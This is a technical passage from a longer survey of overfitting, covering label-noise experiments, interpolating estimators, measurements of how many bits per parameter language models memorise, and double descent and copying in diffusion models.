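Mallinar and colleagues also measured how wrong labels affect test error as the training set grows, whereas earlier sweeps with noisy labels mostly varied the size of the network. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipped various shares of the training labels and trained a large convolutional network until it fitted all of them. Test error rose with the share of wrong labels. As the number of training images increased, the error curves levelled off well above zero.

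The same happened on a much easier task, where the inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions and every point had the same true label. A three-layer network that fitted every noisy label failed to learn this constant rule, even with a large training set and few wrong labels.

On photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, networks whose training stopped at the best moment had test errors that approached zero as the data grew, even with many wrong labels. When training continued until the networks fit every label, their test error, measured against true labels, rose roughly in a straight line with the share of wrong ones. Across the classification experiments, the slope was generally close to one, so 10% wrong labels led to about 10% wrong predictions. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same slope, but nobody has fully explained why networks should match it.

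This is good evidence that standard networks do not overfit benignly on data sets of moderate size, but it can't establish what happens in the limit of infinite data. Mallinar and colleagues also leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks. They flipped labels at random, whereas people who label photographs tend to make mistakes on ambiguous ones.

### Why smooth interpolators fail in a fixed number of dimensions

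Some methods provably lose accuracy when they fit noisy labels exactly, and more data does not remove the loss. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved this for the minimum-norm interpolator with the Laplace kernel when the number of dimensions d is fixed. With high probability, its excess error stays above a positive constant for any kernel width, even one chosen after looking at the data. The theorem assumes that d is odd, that the noise is +1 or −1, and that the inputs fill a ball without large gaps or concentrations. Rakhlin and Zhai expect it to hold for even d too.

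The proof compares the kernel's width with the typical distance between neighbouring training points, which is about n to the power −1/d.

- **If the kernel is not much narrower than this distance,** the interpolator is fairly smooth. It is wrong by 1 at every training point, because it fits the noise there, and it cannot return to the true rule immediately. It is therefore also wrong in a small ball around the point. Each ball has a volume of about 1/n, so n of them cover a constant share of the inputs.
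- **If the kernel is much narrower,** the interpolator drops towards zero between the training points. The balls are then tiny, but the interpolator misses most of the true rule.

Karhadkar and colleagues extended the first argument to many other interpolators. They measure smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which sums the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order. Their theorem covers every interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. It allows many loss functions and noise that varies across inputs, but the order must lie in a limited range that depends on d.

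The proof builds one interpolator from separate bumps around the training points, which gives an upper limit on the smallest norm an interpolator can have. It then shows that many training points have noisy labels and no close neighbours. A function within that limit can't change fast enough to avoid errors around these points.

The minimum error that the theorem guarantees shrinks as γ grows. In three dimensions, with a norm based on squared second derivatives, doubling γ divides that minimum by 64. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a very rough interpolator does lasting harm to accuracy.

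Both results describe what happens as n grows while d stays fixed, and their constants depend on d. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is eight times as much in three dimensions, about 33,000 times in 15 dimensions and about 10²³⁶ times in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. For high-dimensional data, the guaranteed loss of accuracy may therefore be too small to matter at any realistic sample size. The theorems on benign overfitting mostly need more dimensions than examples. Image datasets often fall between these two settings, so experiments such as those of Mallinar and colleagues are a better guide to them than either kind of theorem.

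### Interpolators with narrow spikes

A rough interpolator can in fact predict optimally in a fixed number of dimensions. One such method averages nearby labels and gives each label yᵢ the weight

K((x − xᵢ)/h), with K(u) = 1/|u|^a if |u| is at most 1, and 0 otherwise.

The prediction at x is a weighted average of the labels of the training points within distance h of x. As x approaches a training point, the weight on that point's label goes to infinity, so the average approaches that label and the method fits it exactly. A short distance away, the other labels together outweigh it.

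Suppose the inputs are on a line, a is ¼, and there are 100 training points within a distance h of the new input. Their weights add up to about 133. The training points are about a fiftieth of h apart, but one noisy label gets half of the total weight only if the new input is within about 3 billionths of h from its training point. Away from these spikes around the training points, the prediction is close to an ordinary average of the 100 labels. Its noise variance is about 0.0113σ², compared with 0.01σ² for an ordinary average, so the exact fit loses very little accuracy.

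The distance h controls how much the method smooths, and the exponent a makes it interpolate. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018) proves that with a suitable h, the excess error falls as fast as any method can guarantee under standard smoothness assumptions. For a true rule on a line with bounded slope, the excess error is proportional to n^(−2/3) when h is proportional to n^(−1/3). The exponent a must be less than half the number of dimensions, because otherwise the average squared weight is infinite and the nearest labels have too much influence.

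The idea predates the debate about neural networks. Shepard used such weights in 1968 to draw smooth surfaces through data. In 1998, Devroye and colleagues proved that a version with a = d and no cut-off at h approaches the lowest possible error, but they did not say how fast. *Statistical Optimality of Interpolated Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2018) obtains the optimal rate for a version that averages a chosen number of nearest neighbours.

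*Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies the version of this method without a cut-off, whose overfitting can be benign, tempered or catastrophic depending on the exponent. If the exponent is above d, the few nearest labels have most of the weight, much as in the nearest-neighbour rule. If it is below d, distant points together outweigh nearby ones because there are so many more of them, and the prediction barely depends on where the new input is. If it equals d, the points within each doubling of the distance have about the same total weight.

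Not every local method benefits in this way. Simplicial interpolation extends straight-line interpolation to d dimensions by dividing the space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that its excess error is lower than that of the nearest-neighbour rule but does not go to zero as the number of examples grows. This is because each prediction still averages only the d + 1 labels at the corners of one of these shapes.

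A kernel interpolator can have narrow spikes too. They appear if we add to a smooth kernel a second kernel that equals ρ when its two inputs coincide and drops to zero almost immediately as they move apart. The kernel matrix becomes K + ρI, where K is the matrix of the smooth kernel. The second kernel contributes nothing at a new input that is not extremely close to a training point, so predictions there are exactly those of ridge regression with penalty ρ, but the method still fits every training label. The 100,000 weak features at the start of this section did nearly the same thing, by adding about 10 to the diagonal of ΦΦᵀ and almost nothing to new predictions. This does not contradict the theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues, because such narrow spikes have a very large Sobolev norm.

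*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* compares how much label noise harms five methods on an artificial task where the exact excess error is known. One feature with eight values determines the true label, 16 yes-or-no features are irrelevant, and 15% of the labels are wrong. Each method trained on 4,096 examples and fitted 99.9% of the labels.

| Method | Excess error, percentage points |
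|---|---|
| Stored labels for training inputs, majority vote elsewhere | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| One nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

The first method is the extreme case of a spike. It looks up the label of any input it has seen and otherwise takes a vote among the training examples with the same value of the useful feature. The paper proves that all exact interpolators store the same amount of label noise, here about 2,400 bits, but differ in how much of it affects predictions on new inputs. A single tree often bases a prediction on one training label, which may be wrong. The trees in a forest rely on different training examples, so most of their errors cancel.

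## How much language and image models memorise

Most of the experiments described so far trained a network on the same examples many times, until it fitted nearly every label. Large language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, usually from so much text that they see most of it only once or a few times.

### Parameters and training tokens

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models whose data, code and weights are all public. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The table adds three other models: Mellum2, with figures from Pavlichenko's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026); SmolLM3, with figures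 from *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025); and Qwen3, with figures from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 850 |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion | 10.6 trillion | 880 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
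| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |

Every token is a label to predict and supplies at least one constraint, so none of these models is overparameterized. They could not store their training text either. The text for Olmo 3 7B takes up 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token, while its 7 billion 16-bit weights take up 14 gigabytes. By the bit-counting limit, these weights can hold at most about 0.02 bits of arbitrary information per token, so the model has to predict nearly all of the text from general patterns. An exact fit is also impossible because many documents open with the same words and then continue differently, which gives identical inputs different labels.

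In a single pass, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so its training loss on that passage is effectively a test loss. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes the main training stage of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same family, as one pass over about 4 trillion tokens. "One pass" is only approximate, because popular texts appear on many web pages, and Ettinger and colleagues note that a data mix may repeat some of its sources. But a few repetitions do not bring a model close to fitting trillions of tokens exactly.

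A language model can come close to interpolating a small data set. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, kept the weights of a model with half a billion parameters fixed and trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights (here 550,000), on 800 sequences of random tokens. After about 1,280 passes over the data, the adapter had stored 98% of the information in the sequences.

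### Measuring storage in bits

A model that predicts a sentence well may have memorised it or may have learned general patterns in the language. Random data remove this ambiguity because they contain no patterns to learn. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704.

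If a trained model gives a sequence the probability p, a suitable code can describe the sequence in −log₂ p bits with the model's help. The number of bits stored is therefore

704 − (−log₂ p).

For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to describe the sequence, so it has stored the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits across all training sequences, repeated this for data sets of different sizes, and took the largest total as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or about 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

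Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models memorise facts rather than sequences. They invented people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers, and wrote short biographies in varied wording. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. The estimate of how much a model stored depends only on how well it predicts the names and facts, not the sentences around them. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. They stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

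A single pass over a web corpus may give a model thousands of presentations of a well-known fact, in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

### Why the measurements differ

Three studies from 2026 give further figures. All the values in the table come from transformers trained on random data, and each value counts every trained parameter.

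| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Facts in invented biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | The same | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of random tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Sequences of random tokens | 3.0–3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger data sets | Random links between entities | 2.0–2.2 |
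| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | One random label per example | 0.785 |

Training time accounts for part of the spread. Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of one 2.2-million-parameter model for different lengths of time. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Gradient descent may also fail to find the most compact solution, so each figure is a lower bound on what the architecture can store.

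The lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. The study used dropout and strong weight decay, which both work against memorising, and scored a single label per example instead of 64 tokens. Its networks were also small, with about 5,600 to 21,000 parameters, but size is probably not the main reason for the low figure, because the smallest model of Morris and colleagues, with 80,000 parameters, stored about 4 bits per parameter. The 0.785 figure was meant for the study's own training set-up and is a poor guide to what transformers can store in general.

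Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could recall all of N random facts, such as which of many entities has a given relation to another. They tuned the training settings extensively and presented each fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed grew only as the logarithm of N, so they conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width.

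This is consistent with the bit-counting limit because most of the storage is in the *embeddings*, the separate lists of adjustable numbers that each entity has. For 49,920 facts, the embeddings made up 99% of all parameters, and the rest of the network had 4,617. The facts carry about 700,000 bits, and those 4,617 parameters, at 32 bits each, can hold fewer than 150,000. Counting the embeddings too gives about 2 bits per parameter for the larger data sets, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li.

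Most of the bits in a trained model's weights do not store knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits, the models lost almost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced their capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Measurements on random data overstate how many arbitrary facts an ordinary language model can hold. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that grammar and other structured knowledge take up capacity, leaving an amount for random facts that is far below the raw parameter count.

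### When the data exceed the capacity

As Morris and colleagues added random sequences to the training data, the total number of bits stored rose until it levelled off at the model's capacity. One of their models stored about 3.6 million bits over a wide range of data sizes. That is an average of about 225 of the 704 bits in each sequence when there are 16,000 sequences, and it would be fewer than 4 bits per sequence with a million.

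A model can predict part of a passage of real text from general knowledge of the language, so Morris and colleagues counted as memorised only the bits by which it predicted a training passage better than a reference model trained on much more text. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. Earlier experiments that varied the amount of data found the same kind of peak. Morris and colleagues suggest that when a model can no longer store passages one by one, it has to rely on what they have in common.

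A model can also generalise before it runs out of capacity to memorise. The grokking study trained transformers on half of all the division problems in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. Some of the small models had enough capacity to memorise every training answer, but they learned to divide without a memorising phase. Memorising takes longer when the data would fill more of the model's capacity, and a model that finds the rule sooner generalises first. For random labels, the study's fitted formula gives a memorising time of about 37 passes through the data when the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half.

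When the data are real facts, a shortage of capacity leads to wrong answers. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) points out that a learner with a fixed budget of bits may recall a fact wrongly even though the fact was in its training data. Rare facts are the most prone to such errors. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training text.

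How much a model memorises about a subject also depends on the other text in its training data. When seven eighths of the training tokens in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment were useless text, models stored a twentieth as many bits about people whose facts appeared 100 times as they did without the useless text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half. Multiplying a parameter count by 2 or 3.6 bits can therefore overestimate how much a model trained on web text has memorised.

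### Reciting some passages without fitting them all

Language models can nevertheless reproduce parts of their training text word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models do this more often when they are larger, when the passage appeared more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the text before the passage.

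A model that can recite passages may still be far from interpolating its training set. Suppose that Olmo 3 7B can store 3.6 bits per parameter, or 25 billion bits, and that memorising a token takes 3 bits beyond what the model can predict from general patterns. If it used its whole capacity for this, it could recite 84 million passages of 100 tokens each, or only 0.14% of its training text.

A correct continuation does not prove memorisation either, since a model can complete a common phrase or a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, gave their models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they produced the rest. Models trained on very small datasets always did. As the training set grew, the success rate fell almost to the rate for unseen passages, so the remaining successes came from generalisation.

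The loss on an average passage is also a poor guide to whether the model trained on it. Morris and colleagues classified a passage as training data if the model's loss on it was below a cut-off. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this worked well at 0.8 training tokens per parameter, with a score of 96 where random guessing gives 50. At 7 tokens per parameter, the score was 55. The models in the first table were trained on between 170 and 4,400 tokens per parameter. But a passage that appears hundreds of times in the training data may still be easy to detect and to extract.

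There is some evidence that reciting memorised text depends on parts of the network that other predictions don't need. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed some of the attention heads, the units that combine information from different positions in the text. On memorised sequences, the original models gave the most likely token thousands of times the probability of the second most likely. Removing the heads reduced this ratio to about 40, and the models recited far fewer sequences. Their confidence on other text barely changed.

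### Whether accuracy requires memorising rare examples

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorising can be necessary for high accuracy, because many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases. In his argument, a model memorises an example if it gets the label right only when that example is in the training data, whether or not it can reproduce the input.

Suppose that half of all examples belong to 10,000 rare types, each accounting for one in 20,000 examples. Each type has a yes-or-no label that a model can learn only from an example of that type. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 3,030 of the rare types appear exactly once, and these types make up 15% of new examples. A model that memorises the single example of each type labels these new examples correctly, while one that treats single examples as noise has to guess, which raises its test error by 7.6 percentage points.

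Some one-off examples, meaning those that are the only one of their type in the training data, are outliers that will never recur, and the data do not show which ones. Memorising an outlier does almost no harm, because hardly any new example resembles it, so the best policy is to memorise all the one-off examples. Feldman's theorem shows that each one-off example a model gets wrong raises its expected error by the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once.

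How much memorising helps depends on the tail of rare types. If a million types shared the rare half of the data, about 5,000 of them would appear once. These would make up only 0.25% of new examples, and memorising them would gain about 0.12 points. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests another possible benefit. Penguins differ from other birds in many ways, and a model that stores them as exceptions does not have to distort its general representation of birds to fit them.

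Feldman tested the argument the same year with Chiyuan Zhang, who had worked on the random-label experiments. They trained thousands of image classifiers on random parts of the training data and compared those trained on a given image with those trained without it. For some test images, correct classification depended heavily on a single memorised training image, often one that looked very similar. Removing the memorised images from the training data lowered test accuracy.

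This supports the idea of a long tail, but removing an image also removes any general information it contains. Becker and colleagues' penalty on memorisation challenges the idea more directly, because it raised test accuracy on ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-100, without removing training images. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two ways of training a language model that led to lower test loss and less memorisation than earlier methods of discarding data. Training can therefore reduce memorisation without lowering accuracy, at least when the starting point is not already the best possible one.

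Neither result contradicts the theorem, which doesn't cover data whose rare cases follow from common patterns. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) mentions a stronger theorem from 2021, which shows that high accuracy on some specially constructed problems requires storing even details irrelevant to the task. The 2021 theorem doesn't show that photographs or web text are such problems.

### Why a perfect fit makes an image generator copy

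In Feldman's argument, memorising an unusual example does almost no harm elsewhere, but memorising can ruin the images that *diffusion models* generate. Training adds random noise to an image and teaches a network to predict that noise, which is equivalent to estimating the clean image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

The training penalty is a squared error, so the best possible estimate is an average of the images that could lie behind the noisy one. If the only possible images are the training images x₁ to xₙ, the estimate for a noisy image y is their weighted average, with weights proportional to

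exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/(2s²)),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. (Real models also shrink the image slightly as they add noise, which does not affect the argument.)

Suppose each "image" is a single number, the true distribution is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the training set contains only 0 and 1. For a noisy value of 0.4 and s = 0.1, the weight on 0 is about 22,000 times the weight on 1, so the estimate that fits the training data best is almost exactly 0, while the right estimate for the true distribution is 0.4. As the noise gets smaller, a perfectly fitted model therefore moves every image towards its nearest training image and ends up generating copies of the training data.

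In ordinary regression, an interpolator can confine the effect of label noise to a narrow spike at each training input. A diffusion model is trained on each image with thousands of different noise patterns added, and these noisy copies form a cloud around the image. Fitting all of them determines the prediction throughout the cloud, whichever interpolator is used.

### Double descent in diffusion models

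*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* examines how memorisation depends on model size. The researchers trained U-Nets, convolutional networks common in image generators, with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. Training normally adds fresh noise to an image each time the network sees it. In this study, each image had a fixed set of m noise patterns, so the number of constraints was finite and a large enough network could satisfy them all.

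With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels and m = 8, there are about 16.8 million numbers to predict. As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak at roughly that many parameters, then fell again and levelled off above its first minimum. The largest networks were therefore worse than much smaller ones, which the study calls *malign overfitting*. The gap between them was widest at low noise levels, where the pull towards single training images is strongest.

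The study also solved a simpler model exactly, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Its test loss begins to rise when the number of neurons reaches the number of images n, and peaks when it reaches nm. Past the peak, the variance falls, as in linear regression, but the bias keeps growing and then levels off at a high value.

A second kind of test, which adds fresh noise to the *training* images, shows the reason. The large networks did very well on this test, so the implicit bias of training works as usual and finds an interpolator that handles new noise correctly. But it leads the network to the wrong target, the weighted average of training images, and extra parameters only bring the network closer to that target.

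With m = 1, the simpler model is ordinary regression, and its large versions have the lowest test loss. The harm is already visible at m = 2. Typical diffusion models see each image about 2,000 times with fresh noise. If the same count of constraints held for CIFAR-10, the peak would come at about 300 billion parameters. The researchers do not expect the count to hold exactly for other networks, but it suggests that real image generators have far fewer parameters than the peak, in the range where test loss rises with model size.

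Large diffusion models can still produce new images because their training stops early enough. The study cites 2025 work by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, who found that the training time a model needs to generate good images does not depend on the number of training images, while the time before it begins to copy them grows roughly in proportion to that number.

When the researchers stopped training each U-Net at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and larger networks were always better. The best of these early-stopped networks beat every fully trained one. A standard measure of image quality still had a peak, perhaps because image quality is not quite at its best when test loss is lowest. The experiments used one collection of faces and networks far smaller than those in commercial image generators, some of which reproduce part of their training data.
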